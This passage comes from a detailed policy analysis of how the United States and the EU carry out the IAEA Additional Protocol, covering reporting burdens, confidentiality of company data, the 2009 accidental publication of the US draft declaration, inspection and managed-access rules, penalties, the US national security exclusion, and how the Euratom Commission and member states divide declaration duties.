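The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a separate estimate for its own collection, which appears to take far more time than BIS's reports. In April 2026 it expected 11 respondents to spend 4,026 hours a year, or 366 hours each. Four months earlier, it had estimated 3,234 hours for ten respondents.

Most of this probably has little to do with the Additional Protocol. The collection also covers the older safeguards agreement, under which selected licensees keep accounts of their nuclear material and report how much they hold and how much moves in or out. They must also admit inspectors and tell the NRC at once if material may be missing. The estimate includes about six holders of nuclear material in US Caribbean territories, which have their own safeguards agreement. In its notices, the NRC does not separate the hours for the Additional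 Protocol from the rest, and BIS already counts the time that NRC licensees spend on the protocol's forms.

As a rough comparison, a location that describes its activities to BIS once a year on a few forms spends hours on the work, while a licensee that accounts for material continuously and has inspections and IAEA visits spends weeks.

### Costs outside the estimates

BIS's estimate of hours is meant to cover reading the instructions and searching for the data, as well as filling in the form. But BIS multiplies a time per form by the number of forms it receives, so it leaves out the time spent by organisations that check and find they have nothing to report. A university that asks forty laboratories about their work and takes legal advice on two doubtful projects before concluding that neither counts may spend more time than a university that reports. If a hundred universities each spent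 ten hours on such a check, they would use more time than BIS counts for all the forms in the country.

Legal advice also costs more than BIS's hourly rate. An outside lawyer charges several times what a mid-level official earns, and companies need one for the doubtful cases, such as what "specifically authorised" means for a reactor company. BIS also assigns no cost to keeping a contact person reachable at all hours in case the IAEA asks for a visit.

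Little outside evidence is available for correcting the estimates. The 2002 inquiry drew two replies, from NEI and the uranium enrichment company USEC. USEC said it could not yet estimate the cost of complying because Congress had not passed the law and the Commerce Department had not written the rules. No university or university association replied, although universities do some of the research that NEI expected to bear the largest burden.

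The 2008 draft rule drew only one comment, which was about secrecy, not cost. The lack of other comments is weak evidence that the burden was acceptable, since many may have missed the notice. BIS also received no comments when it invited them on the paperwork in 2011, 2014, 2020 and 2023. This is stronger evidence, because by then the reporting organizations had experience with the forms. If the forms had taken weeks instead of hours, at least one of these organizations or a trade association would probably have complained.

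That argument only works for large errors. A body whose report is estimated to take seven hours a year would need a good part of that time to write a comment, so it has little reason to object even if the report really takes fifteen or twenty. Organisations also do not always answer when asked directly. Two of the nine that the Commerce Department chose for its time estimates never replied.

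## United States: protecting trade secrets and enforcing the duty to report

Only one organisation commented on BIS's draft rule in 2008, and it was worried about its trade secrets. Companies have to report little on the forms, but some of it would interest a competitor. For instance, the start-up developing lasers to enrich uranium must tell BIS how far its work has progressed and who its sponsors and partners are. Officials at several other agencies may then handle that information before it reaches the IAEA in Vienna.

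### From the company to Vienna

*Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the first US declaration through the offices that handled it. Commerce officials combined the reports in a password-protected database that ran on IAEA software. The Energy and Defense Departments and the NRC reviewed the draft. It then went to the State Department, the President's National Security Council and the White House clerks. The clerks delivered it to Congress because the President had to submit the draft there 60 days before sending it to the IAEA.

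| Stage | Who may see the information | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's report | BIS staff | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests; password on the database |
| Combined draft | Reviewers at Commerce, Energy, Defense and the NRC | The same exemption; each agency's rules for sensitive but unclassified papers |
| Clearance | State Department, National Security Council, White House clerks | The same exemption; the State Department's own handling rules |
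| Review by Congress | Members and staff | Whatever instructions come with the document |
| Declaration in Vienna | IAEA staff who need it for their work | The IAEA's confidentiality regime |

The exemption in the table comes from the 2006 statute. Under section 8131 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, information "reported to, or otherwise acquired by" the government under that statute or the protocol is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses.

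FOIA's third exemption covers information that another statute protects. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, that statute must leave officials no discretion to release the information, set criteria for withholding it, or refer to particular types of matter. A court then checks whether the records fall within the statute. Section 8131 appears to meet both tests, because it describes a particular type of information and covers everything a company writes on a form. Statutes passed after 28 October 2009 must also expressly cite the third exemption. Section 8131 does not cite it but predates this requirement, whereas a new reporting law that copied its wording would not qualify.

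Companies do not have to mark which parts of a form are secret or prove that publication would hurt them, because Section 8131 exempts everything they report from public disclosure, even a laboratory's street address. The words "otherwise acquired" extend this protection to what officials learn during an inspection.

The older US law on chemical weapons works differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to collect information from industry, but under section 6744, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* provision for that treaty, only "confidential business information" is exempt from FOIA. Officials therefore have to separate the confidential parts of a report from the rest. The section also lists cases in which the government does share the confidential parts:

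- with the convention's international secretariat and other member states, as the treaty requires
- with a congressional committee, if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing
- with other federal agencies, to enforce this law "or any other law"
- with anyone, if the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest

The government must normally give a company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, before disclosing the company's information in the national interest. An official or an employee of the international secretariat who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years.

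The nuclear law needs no exceptions because it forbids so little, although its blanket coverage makes it seem more generous to companies. Section 8131 takes away the public's right to demand the information under FOIA. It does not stop agencies from passing reports to each other, require the government to notify a company before publishing something, or make a leak a crime. The Trade Secrets Act, a general law, partly closes that gap by making federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority liable to up to a year in prison. Neither law offers much protection when an official publishes a document by mistake.

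### How the first declaration ended up on the internet

On 7 May 2009 the Government Printing Office (GPO) posted the entire 266-page draft declaration on its public website, though nobody had filed a FOIA request for it.

The trouble began with how the combined draft was labelled. The Energy Department and the NRC had treated their contributions as "Official Use Only", but only two site diagrams in the draft carried that marking. The IAEA's software had stamped the draft "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", the IAEA's highest level, which has no legal force in the United States. Commerce officials told GAO that they could not use the software to add an American marking, so they would have had to print, stamp and scan each page. They and their colleagues also assumed that nobody would publish the document.

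The State Department called the declaration's contents "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that some other agencies do not use. The President repeated those words in the message to Congress and cited the FOIA exemption, but did not write "do not publish". The parliamentarian of the House of Representatives read only the message, not the declaration, saw that the document was unclassified and ordered it printed.

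A House clerk had doubts, so she locked the document in a safe and asked four offices what to do. An IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each state decides whether to publish its own declaration. The House security office referred her to others. She came to believe that the White House clerks had approved the printing, though they later disputed this. She sent the draft to GPO the next day. Employees there proofread the President's message twice and scanned the declaration, checking only its page numbers and format. The GPO Inspector General found no wrongdoing by the printers, because the customer is responsible for identifying sensitive documents.

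The draft was online for more than three weeks before the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that follows government secrecy, noticed it and posted its own copy. GPO then removed the document, but other websites still had the text in October. GPO also recalled the printed copies, and by December it had about 670 of the more than 900 in a safe.

Officials from Commerce, Energy and the NRC told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Most of the information was already public in scattered places, but the officials thought that collecting it in one document made it sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists, in *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, found it surprising that GAO accepted the "sensitive" label and recommended stricter handling after a leak that caused no harm.

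That criticism has some force on national security, but it does not settle whether companies were harmed. The Speaker of the House had asked GAO who was responsible for the leak and whether it had harmed national security. She had not asked about commercial harm, so GAO's finding does not cover whether a firm lost a business advantage. The draft did include commercial premises, among them a Westinghouse site in Pittsburgh, according to Dark Reading's *Government Accidently Posts Sensitive Nuclear Documents Online*. The short forms probably limited any commercial loss, since manufacturers disclose so little on theirs.

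GAO recommended that Commerce, Energy, State and the NRC sign an agreement on how to mark and handle future drafts. Energy and State agreed. The NRC took no position at first, but in February 2010 it wrote to the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee to say that it agreed too (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010). Commerce, which holds the companies' reports, did not comment on the recommendations.

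### When inspectors come

An inspection can expose far more than a form can, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has much more detailed rules for inspections, set out in Part 784 of its regulations. When the IAEA announces a visit, BIS faxes the owner a notice with the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing that place, the planned activities, the expected duration and the inspectors' names. The owner has four hours to tell BIS whether it consents and whether it wants help preparing.

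The owner can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason" under the inspection provisions of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. BIS then asks a judge for an administrative search warrant, usually without the owner taking part. To get the warrant, the government must either have specific evidence that required information is wrong or incomplete and that the place contains proof, or have selected the place under a general plan with neutral criteria. A vague question from the IAEA might not meet either condition. If the IAEA gives only the minimum 24 hours' notice and the owner takes all four hours allowed to answer, BIS has at most 20 hours to get the warrant.

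Officials may enter without consent or a warrant when the protocol allows notice of two hours or less, which happens on sites that inspectors are already visiting. The entry must still comply with the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

If the owner wants help, BIS can send an advance team for free, though one may not be available with only 24 hours' notice. A host team led by a Commerce official accompanies the inspectors throughout the visit, which cannot take place without it. BIS may add staff from other agencies to the host team, but not from the Environmental Protection Agency or the agencies that enforce mine and workplace safety. BIS gives no reason for this exclusion, but it presumably wanted to reassure companies that a nuclear inspection would not turn into a search for other offences.

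The company may use up to an hour at the start to explain the premises and safety rules and propose a plan for the visit. The host team carries out managed access by removing sensitive papers from offices and covering displays, stores and equipment. If this prevents the inspectors from doing what they came for, the host team must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

Several kinds of company record stay closed to the inspectors unless the host team leader decides otherwise:

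- financial data, except production figures
- sales and marketing data, except shipments
- prices
- personnel files
- patent data
- records kept for environmental or workplace safety rules
- research data, except what the company reported on AP-3 or AP-4

Inspectors can therefore ask the laser start-up about what it wrote on its AP-4, but they normally do not see its laboratory notebooks. They cannot remove a document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. BIS also cannot seek access for environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, until the President has reported to Congress that he will allow the sampling.

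The owner first identifies what is confidential, but the host team leader makes the final decision. After hearing from the company and the rest of the team, the leader can open any of the closed records if this is "appropriate and necessary" for the visit. The leader also consults the company before agreeing with the inspectors on which areas they may see. Part 784 gives the company no right to appeal these decisions.

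A company therefore has more influence before the visit than during it. Besides refusing consent, it can ask the government to negotiate a special arrangement with the IAEA that sets in advance the managed access procedures for the company's premises. The company may help prepare for those negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them, and it can still refuse consent later. After a visit, BIS sends the company the IAEA's final report and considers the company's comments when drafting the US response.

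### The objections of 2008

The organisation that commented on the draft rule raised three objections. The first was that reports on exports and imports would reveal sensitive details, such as the internal components of enrichment equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the NRC would regulate the export reports and publish a list of categories for them, and that importers would have to report only when the IAEA asked.

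This reply left the problem to another agency without solving it. The categories hide some detail, but they are narrow. The list in BIS's own rule, which BIS expected the NRC's to match, includes supersonic nozzles and rotary shaft seals for one type of laser enrichment plant. An exporter that reports such an item reveals which technology its customer is using. BIS could have acknowledged this problem, although it could not have removed it, because the protocol itself requires states to declare these exports.

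The commenter also complained that the draft had no clear standard for what was confidential during a visit and did not make clear who would decide. It wanted operators to be able to identify such information. BIS answered that the owner or operator decides "in the first instance", and pointed to the advance team, the closed records and the duty to consult. This met the commenter's request for operators to have a say, but BIS did not supply a standard. If a company and a host team leader disagree about whether the layout of a production line is confidential, for example, they have little basis for settling it except the purpose of the visit.

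The last objection was that BIS had defined managed access without explaining how its officials would carry it out, so inspectors might see commercial secrets by accident. BIS replied that its team would work out a plan with each location to suit the circumstances, and that locations did not need to write one beforehand. It also referred the commenter to the NRC.

A case-by-case approach makes sense for premises as different as a uranium mine and a university laboratory. But the company and BIS may have only a day to agree on the plan, possibly without an advance team, for a place the IAEA has never visited. According to BIS, sites that the IAEA has selected for safeguards must have a managed access or security plan at all times. A company with valuable secrets would be wise to prepare one too, even though BIS does not require it.

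The three objections concerned what companies would have to report and what inspectors would see. None of them, at least in BIS's summary, dealt with how the US government would protect the combined declaration. Six months after BIS published these replies, the government failed to keep that declaration secret.

### Penalties for not reporting

A company that doesn't trust the government to protect its secrets may be tempted to report less than it should. BIS has two routine ways to check. It can send a compliance review letter, which the company must answer within 30 days, or it can inspect and copy the records behind a report. Part 786 requires the company to keep those records for three years from the report's due date or the day the report was sent, whichever is later, and to make them accessible at the location. Once an agency has asked for a record, the company cannot destroy it without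 that agency's written permission.

Part 785 and the Act punish two groups of violations, and only when somebody commits them "willfully".

| Violation | Maximum civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, disrupting, delaying or impeding an authorised visit | $39,106, with each day a separate violation | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both |
| Failing to send a report, keep records or let officials see and copy them | $39,106 per violation | The same |

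The Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $25,000, and the 2017 edition of Part 785 repeated that figure. The higher amount comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, as it stood in August 2026. It has not risen in 2026 because the White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. Vought's (2026) *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* gave that instruction because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data that the law requires for an increase.

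The maximum fine for a missing nuclear report is $39,106. That is about four times the $9,624 maximum for reporting failures under the chemical weapons law, and about a tenth of the $374,474 maximum under the main export control statute, which BIS also enforces. A large manufacturer could easily afford the fine, so the threat of prison probably matters more to the official who signs the form.

Before charging anyone, BIS sends a letter offering to discuss a settlement. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice, and the company has 15 business days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge considers the gravity of the violation, any earlier ones and the company's ability to pay. Under the Act, the judge must also consider how culpable the company was and whether it had an internal compliance programme, two factors that Part 785 does not name. The Commerce Secretary,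 or an official acting for the Secretary, can change the decision within 60 days, after which the company can go to a federal appeals court.

The word "willfully" matters most for the organisations that BIS has trouble finding. A university that fails to report because it has never heard of the rule has broken its duty, but probably not wilfully, and so would face no penalty. A university that ignores a compliance letter, however, can hardly plead ignorance. The government can also ask a federal court to order the missing report, and the Act does not require proof of wilfulness for such an order. Both remedies depend on BIS learning that the university does reportable work.

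Refusing an inspection is similar. The Act allows an owner to withhold consent without a reason, so an initial refusal is presumably not a violation, but keeping inspectors out after a judge has issued a warrant would be.

### Why missing reports are hard to count

Part 785 requires BIS to post its formal notices, settlement agreements and final orders on its website, so the public should be able to find out if BIS penalises a company. But a company that receives a compliance letter and files a late report does not appear there. A short or empty list of penalties could therefore mean that nearly everyone complies, that BIS resolves problems by letter, or that it has not found the offenders.

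In 2009, GAO and the GPO inspector general investigated how the declaration became public, but not whether it listed every company it should have.

To estimate how many reports are missing, an outsider would need a list of the organisations that should have reported and a list of those that did. Section 8131 lets the government withhold the second list. This exemption protects the start-up's sponsors from competitors, but it also prevents researchers and journalists from checking BIS's work. The chemical weapons law does not give this blanket protection to the non-confidential parts of a report, so an outsider has a better chance of finding out at least who reported under that law.

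BIS is better placed to find unreported projects because it has the reports. For federally funded research, it could compare them with government grant and contract records and contact the partners that laboratories name on their forms. This would find some of the missing projects, though grant titles are often too general to show whether the work is reportable. There are no grant records for private research on enrichment and reprocessing.

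## United States: keeping national security activities out of the declaration

The United States makes nuclear weapons and never intended to tell the IAEA about that work, so its negotiators added a national security exclusion to the model text that lets it leave such work out of its declaration. Applying the exclusion is complicated because weapons laboratories also do civil research, and companies that make reactor parts may also work for the Defense Department.

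### What Article 1 allows

Under Article 1.b, the United States applies the whole protocol except where this would give inspectors access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with such activities. Article 1.c also gives it the right to use managed access to protect these activities, places and information.

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recorded in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) that, before the Senate voted, officials read these words to mean that the United States alone decides what has direct national security significance. Linton Brooks, who ran the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, testified that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation", and that the IAEA had no right to challenge it.

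Ambassador Kenneth Brill had already told the IAEA much the same in a letter to its Director General on 30 April 2002. He wrote that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions and did not have to justify doing so to anyone. The protocol allows the IAEA to question whether a declaration is correct and complete, but Brill expected it to judge only whether the information about civil activities was complete, correct and consistent.

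The IAEA never replied to the letter. The committee's staff asked IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna about it and found no sign of objection. The IAEA's Board had approved the American protocol in 1998, so the agency had certainly accepted the exclusion, but its silence is weaker evidence that it accepted everything in the letter. The letter carries more weight in the United States. The Senate made its consent subject to the letter's principles, and Congress repeated them in the findings of the 2006 statute, now in the U.S. Code.

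The NRC's FAQ on its *Additional Protocol* page describes the American text as "nearly identical" to the model apart from the article on national security. That is true of the wording, but this article can override all the others. Japan may have broken its agreement if it leaves a laboratory out of its declaration. When a laboratory is missing from the US declaration, officials may have excluded it or the laboratory may never have heard of BIS, and the IAEA can't tell from the declaration which happened.

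### Leaving an activity out, or limiting what inspectors see

If the United States excludes an activity from its declaration, the IAEA receives no entry about it and cannot visit. Under managed access, the United States declares what the activity is and where it takes place, and inspectors may visit, but their hosts limit what they see.

| Provision | What it protects | What the IAEA learns | Who can use it |
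|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion (Article 1.b) | National security | Nothing | The United States |
| Managed access (Article 1.c) | National security | The declared facts, and whatever the hosts let inspectors see | The United States |
| Managed access (Article 7) | Trade secrets, safety, information that could help others build weapons | The same | Any state with the model's terms |

Brooks called managed access under Article 1.c "more robust" than ordinary managed access. In June 1998 the United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of measures for this kind of access. Hosts may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to part of a location. The Senate recorded its understanding that the list only gives examples, so officials can use other measures.

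The government decides whether it could give inspectors access to an activity before deciding whether to declare it. Brooks stated the Energy Department's policy: "If we can't provide access, we won't declare the activity." Brill's letter set the same rule for the whole government, under which the United States would declare only unclassified activities that it could open enough for inspectors to check.

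This rule also excludes work that is not secret. For example, researchers might test a furnace for civil reactor fuel in a building inside a weapons plant. The furnace is not secret, but the Energy Department leaves it out of the declaration if inspectors cannot reach it without learning about the weapons work. A state without nuclear weapons would have to declare the furnace and then arrange managed access. The American rule does help the IAEA in one way, because inspectors should be able to check anything the United States has declared.

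The Defense Department planned to exclude all its own facilities. It expected to rely on managed access only at Energy Department sites where some of its work was at risk.

### The Senate's conditions and the 2006 law

The committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to none and attached two conditions, which the full Senate adopted. They bind the President but are not part of the agreement with the IAEA. Before completing ratification, the President had to certify that the government would do four things within the following 180 days:

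- bring regulations on the exclusion into force, in line with principles that officials had already shown the committee
- apply managed access according to guidance agreed among the agencies
- finish security and counter-intelligence training at any declared locations of direct national security significance
- complete vulnerability assessments of activities, locations and information with that significance

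The first declaration had the same deadline, so the protections had to be in place by the time the IAEA learned which places it might visit. The principles for using the exclusion are in a classified study, so the public doesn't know how officials decide what has "direct national security significance."

In a vulnerability assessment, specialists work out what inspectors could learn at a site and how to stop them from learning anything sensitive. Officials assessed ten Energy Department facilities in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 they considered the assumptions behind those assessments outdated. The committee worried that so few assessments had been done.

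The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, expected each Energy Department assessment to take about ten engineers five days and cost $220,000. It expected the whole protocol to cost federal agencies $20 million to $30 million at the start and $10 million to $15 million a year afterwards, mostly to protect national security and companies' secrets. Even if this forecast was as inaccurate as BIS's forecast for visits, guarding secrets would still cost far more than the roughly $48,000 a year that companies and universities spend on reporting.

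In the 2006 statute, Congress went further than the Senate's conditions. Under section 8161 of the U.S. Code, the United States may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department location "of direct national security significance", or let the IAEA inspect it. Article 1.b allows officials to exclude such locations, but section 8161 requires them to do so for the two departments' sensitive sites, including weapons plants that closed long ago.

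The statute treats private contractors' premises differently. It bars the government from giving the IAEA sensitive information about any place associated with the two departments' activities, but not from declaring the place itself. A contractor's factory can therefore appear in the declaration if its entry reveals nothing sensitive.

Section 8161 is in tension with the Senate's condition on training, which assumed that the United States would declare some locations of direct national security significance. The condition could still apply to contractors' premises. Officials may also treat a building used for civil research as a separate location from the weapons laboratory around it. They presumably make some such distinction, because in 2004 the Energy Department expected the protocol to affect nearly all its major laboratories and facilities.

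The statute also restricts environmental sampling. Before allowing any, the President must determine that the sampling is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything sensitive. Under Section 8154, "setting a good example of cooperation" does not make sampling necessary, although the United States accepted the agreement largely to set an example.

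### A university with civil and defence work

The Defense Department was also concerned about places it did not own, including universities, fuel plants and factories that worked for it. The budget office reported that there could be more than 500 of them, counting Energy Department laboratories.

A university might develop a reprocessing method with an Energy Department grant, using no nuclear material, while doing secret work for the Defense Department in the same building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting rules cover only civil activities, so the university would not report the defence project. It would still have to report the reprocessing project on form AP-3, leaving out any classified information. Only the government can decide to invoke the national security exclusion.

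A contractor can alert the Defense Department official who manages its contract. Under the department's procurement rules, in DFARS's *National security exclusion*, a manager who learns that a contractor has to report must either assess whether and how inspectors could safely be given access, or send the department's treaty office a written case for excluding the location. The rules require a review of former activities as well as current ones.

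The government could then keep the reprocessing project in the declaration unchanged, keep it in with a plan for managed access, or remove it. It might remove the project even if the project itself is harmless. Peter Lichtenbaum, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, gave the Senate committee the similar example of a company making equipment near an unrelated secret programme. Declaring the equipment could draw attention to the location, so the government might leave the company out of the declaration even though it had reported correctly.

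The department whose secrets are at stake decides alone what to exclude from the declaration. This makes sense because Commerce may know little about the secret programme, but it also gives departments a reason to exclude too much. A department that declares a sensitive place may reveal a secret, while it is mainly the State Department that has to deal with the diplomatic problems caused by a declaration that leaves out a lot.

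Draft entries from Energy Department laboratories go through extra checks. In 2004 the department planned for security staff at each laboratory to examine the entries before headquarters and the Defense Department reviewed them. The entries would then go to Commerce for the combined draft.

The government can also exclude a project it has already declared. If the university takes on more sensitive work, officials can remove the reprocessing project from the next declaration. They can also invoke the exclusion after the IAEA has asked for a visit, or even while inspectors are there. Removing the project later is less discreet than never declaring it, because the IAEA still has the earlier entry and may wonder why it was removed.

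Congress received notice before the first declaration. At least 60 days before any revision goes to the IAEA, the President must also send Congress a list of the places to be added or removed, give reasons, and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each place on the list. Under the Senate's terms, Congress can block an addition on security grounds by passing a joint resolution.

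The 60-day rule limits the time agencies have to check new locations. For a declaration due on 15 May, the list of changes must reach Congress by 16 March, about six weeks after companies report. In 2004 the committee left out a 60-day advance notice because it thought the yearly update might not be ready in time, but Congress still put one into the statute.

These checks are designed to catch locations that should not be in the declaration and are much less likely to find ones that officials have left out unnecessarily. If an agency excludes a location before it ever appears in the declaration, the statute does not require the President to list it for Congress, because it is neither an addition nor a removal.

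### Britain's original protocol

Britain also had nuclear weapons to protect, but its original protocol, which took effect on 30 April 2004, contains no national security exclusion in its first article (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom*, 2005). Instead, most of the items to be declared cover only work linked to a state without nuclear weapons.

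| Item | What Britain had to declare | What the United States has to declare, unless excluded |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed fuel-cycle research | Work for, with or "otherwise relevant to" a state without nuclear weapons | All of it |
| Listed manufacturing | Work linked to fuel-cycle operations in such a state | All of it |
| Uranium mines | Mines producing for such a state | All of them |
| Exports of listed equipment | Exports to such states outside Euratom | All of them |

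A British factory that made centrifuge parts only for a British enrichment plant would normally have stayed out of the declaration. If it also supplied a plant in Japan, Britain would have had to declare it. A comparable US factory has to report in both cases, and the US government declares it unless the government applies the national security exclusion.

Britain limited its declarations to information that might be useful to the IAEA. The agency had no need to find out whether Britain was making nuclear weapons, but British research and trade might provide clues to a secret programme elsewhere. The American government took a similar view of inspections. Brill wrote that he expected the IAEA to visit American locations to improve its work in states without nuclear weapons. Even so, the United States agreed to declare purely domestic civil work, which the original British protocol mostly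 left out.

The British terms reduce the number of organisations that a government has to ask, but they make the question harder to answer. A researcher usually knows who pays for her work, but she may not know whether it is "otherwise relevant" to another country, particularly if a partner passes on the results. She does not have to judge this on the American forms, because she reports the work and officials decide what to remove. A government that removes activities after collecting the reports has to collect more of them, including some that it will never use.

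These terms describe Britain's position only before 31 December 2020, when its transition out of Euratom ended and a new protocol took effect.

### How much the exclusion leaves

A promise to declare nuclear work may seem worth little if a government can leave out whatever it likes without explanation. This objection is hard to answer legally, because the IAEA could hardly prove that a missing entry broke the agreement. In 2004, Susan Burk of the State Department, who supported the protocol, acknowledged in testimony that inspections in the United States would mainly serve a "symbolic purpose". That same year Senator Joseph Biden, who wanted the Senate to ratify the protocol quickly, described the older American safeguards offer as "more symbolic than real".

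In practice, the United States has declared a good deal. The draft of its first declaration ran to 266 pages, and dozens of locations report to BIS each year. However, BIS receives these reports before the government excludes anything, and the government does not publish how many entries it removes.

The sharp drop in official estimates of how many places the protocol would affect does not show that agencies excluded many of them for national security reasons. In 2004 the State Department estimated that 1,775 places might be open to inspection, but by 2008 Commerce expected only 129 locations and sites to report. The earlier figure included about 1,000 abandoned uranium mines, and BIS later decided not to ask about mines that had closed before 2008. It also included 35 Energy Department sites, which do not report to BIS. Commerce's estimate for other commercial locations also fell sharply,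 but it counted those that would have to report, before any agency had removed any.

The IAEA can therefore learn a lot about American civil industry from the declaration, but it can't use the declaration to conclude that anything is absent from the country. Supporting that conclusion is the main purpose of a declaration from a state without nuclear weapons.

The exclusion might also encourage other governments to demand one. Brooks answered that they could not have it, because only recognised nuclear weapon states have that right. States without nuclear weapons must accept every measure in the model protocol. This settles the legal point, but a reluctant government could still complain about unequal treatment. The exclusion is public, because the IAEA circulated the American protocol to all its members in March 2009 as an addendum to *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*.

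Other states do not appear to have copied the exclusion. According to Brooks, the United States was the only nuclear weapon state to accept all of the Model Additional Protocol. Biden was more worried about delay, arguing that countries such as Iran had "a potent excuse" for not ratifying their protocols as long as the United States had not ratified its own.

Defenders of the American approach say that the declaration was meant to show other countries that reporting would not harm their businesses, not to prove that the United States had no secret nuclear work. When states negotiated the model protocol in the 1990s, several industrialised countries resisted the wider duties because they feared that their companies would bear costs that American competitors escaped. To overcome that resistance, the United States promised to accept the same terms.

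The exclusion does not weaken this argument much, because it does not cover ordinary business concerns such as avoiding paperwork or protecting trade secrets. Brooks told the senators that it was "not a national inconvenience exemption". On these matters, a US company has the same rights under the protocol as a foreign competitor. The United States may leave a company next to a secret programme out of its declaration, but the company still has to fill in the forms.

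Timing is a bigger problem for the defenders. Japan, South Korea and the EU's non-nuclear members all had protocols in force by April 2004, more than four years before American companies sent in their first reports, so the American declaration cannot have persuaded them. The American promise may have persuaded them, since the United States signed in June 1998, before Japan or the EU states did. Burk testified that several allies had cited the promise when asking their parliaments to approve their own protocols.

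The American example also gives little evidence of how regular inspections affect a business, though American companies can show that the forms take little time. The United States had opened more than 250 civil facilities to the IAEA under its older agreement, but in over two decades inspectors had visited only 18 of them, and never more than five in a year. In a state without nuclear weapons, the IAEA would have had to inspect all of them. Officials expected the Additional Protocol to add only a few visits a year.

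## European Union: a duty shared between the Commission and the member states

In the European Union, each member state without nuclear weapons declares some of the items to the IAEA and the European Commission declares the rest, whereas in the United States several agencies combine their information into a single declaration. The Commission takes part because it runs the safeguards of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has its own inspectors and collects its own accounts of civil nuclear material. The protocol that thirteen states signed in 1998 now covers 26 of the EU's 27 members. France, the only member with nuclear weapons, has a separate protocol.

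### Who declares what

Article 2 of the protocol, as the Centre for International Law reproduces it, divides the items like this.

| Item | Who declares it | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Member state | Universities, institutes, companies |
| Listed manufacturing | Member state | Factories |
| Exports of listed equipment | Member state | Exporters |
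| Ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | Member state | Ministries, power companies |
| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Commission | Mining companies |
| Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Commission | Chemical and metal companies, traders |
| Nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards | Commission | Small users, such as laboratories |
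| Buildings on nuclear sites | Both | Operators and their neighbours |
| Certain waste on which safeguards have ended | Both | Waste and reprocessing companies |

The member states alone hold the two weaker duties. They must make "every reasonable effort" to give the IAEA information about private enrichment or reprocessing research, and about places near a site when the IAEA asks about them.

The duty is divided according to what Euratom law covers. Article 1 of *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) applies to anyone who sets up or operates an installation for producing, processing, storing, disposing of or otherwise using nuclear material. These operators already send the Commission accounts of their material, usually every month, so the Commission can prepare much of its declaration from its own files. But a university group that tests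 a reprocessing solvent on non-radioactive stand-ins has no such installation, and neither does a factory that makes centrifuge rotor tubes, so the regulation imposes no duty on either. A government that wants them to report needs a national law.

The Commission is responsible for mines because Euratom law counts ore as nuclear material, but the IAEA does not. A mining company must describe a new mine to the Commission at least 120 days before extraction starts. By 31 January each year, it must also report how much ore it shipped from each mine in the previous year.

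Another reason applies to impure uranium and thorium. A state with its own protocol adds up its smaller stocks and compares the total with the declaration limit, which is ten tons for uranium. In the EU, this total covers all the states under the protocol together, so no single government has the figures to calculate it.

This can involve companies such as OMG Kokkola Chemicals, a Finnish cobalt producer. *Nuclear Safeguards in Finland 2004* (Karila 2005), the yearly report of the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK, describes how the company got a uranium solution as a by-product of purifying cobalt. It had about 1.7 tons of uranium in storage at the end of 2004. If the solution was still too impure for fuel or enrichment, the stock was too small for its own entry but large enough to count towards the EU total. The company had a licence for up to 20 tons, so it could have passed the ten-ton limit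 without asking for a new one.

An organisation can also move from one system to the other. When a university in the EU tests a state-funded furnace for fuel pellets without using uranium, its government declares the project without the Commission's involvement. If the engineers switch to uranium, the laboratory becomes an installation under Euratom law. The laboratory must then submit a description of its facility to the Commission and account for its nuclear material, and the government no longer has to declare the project as research.

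The Commission and the member states divide responsibility for the IAEA's visits in much the same way. Before inspectors go to a site, a mine or a declared stock of uranium, the agency notifies both the state and the Commission. For a laboratory or factory outside a site, it notifies only the state. Only the state can request managed access, even at a mine that the Commission declared, so a company worried about its trade secrets has to persuade its government to make the request.

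### Trade inside the EU, and tasks that states can hand over

Article 2 covers exports of listed equipment "out of the Community". A German company that sells a reactor coolant pump to a Spanish power plant is not exporting it in this sense, and the pump does not pass through customs, where an official might notice it.

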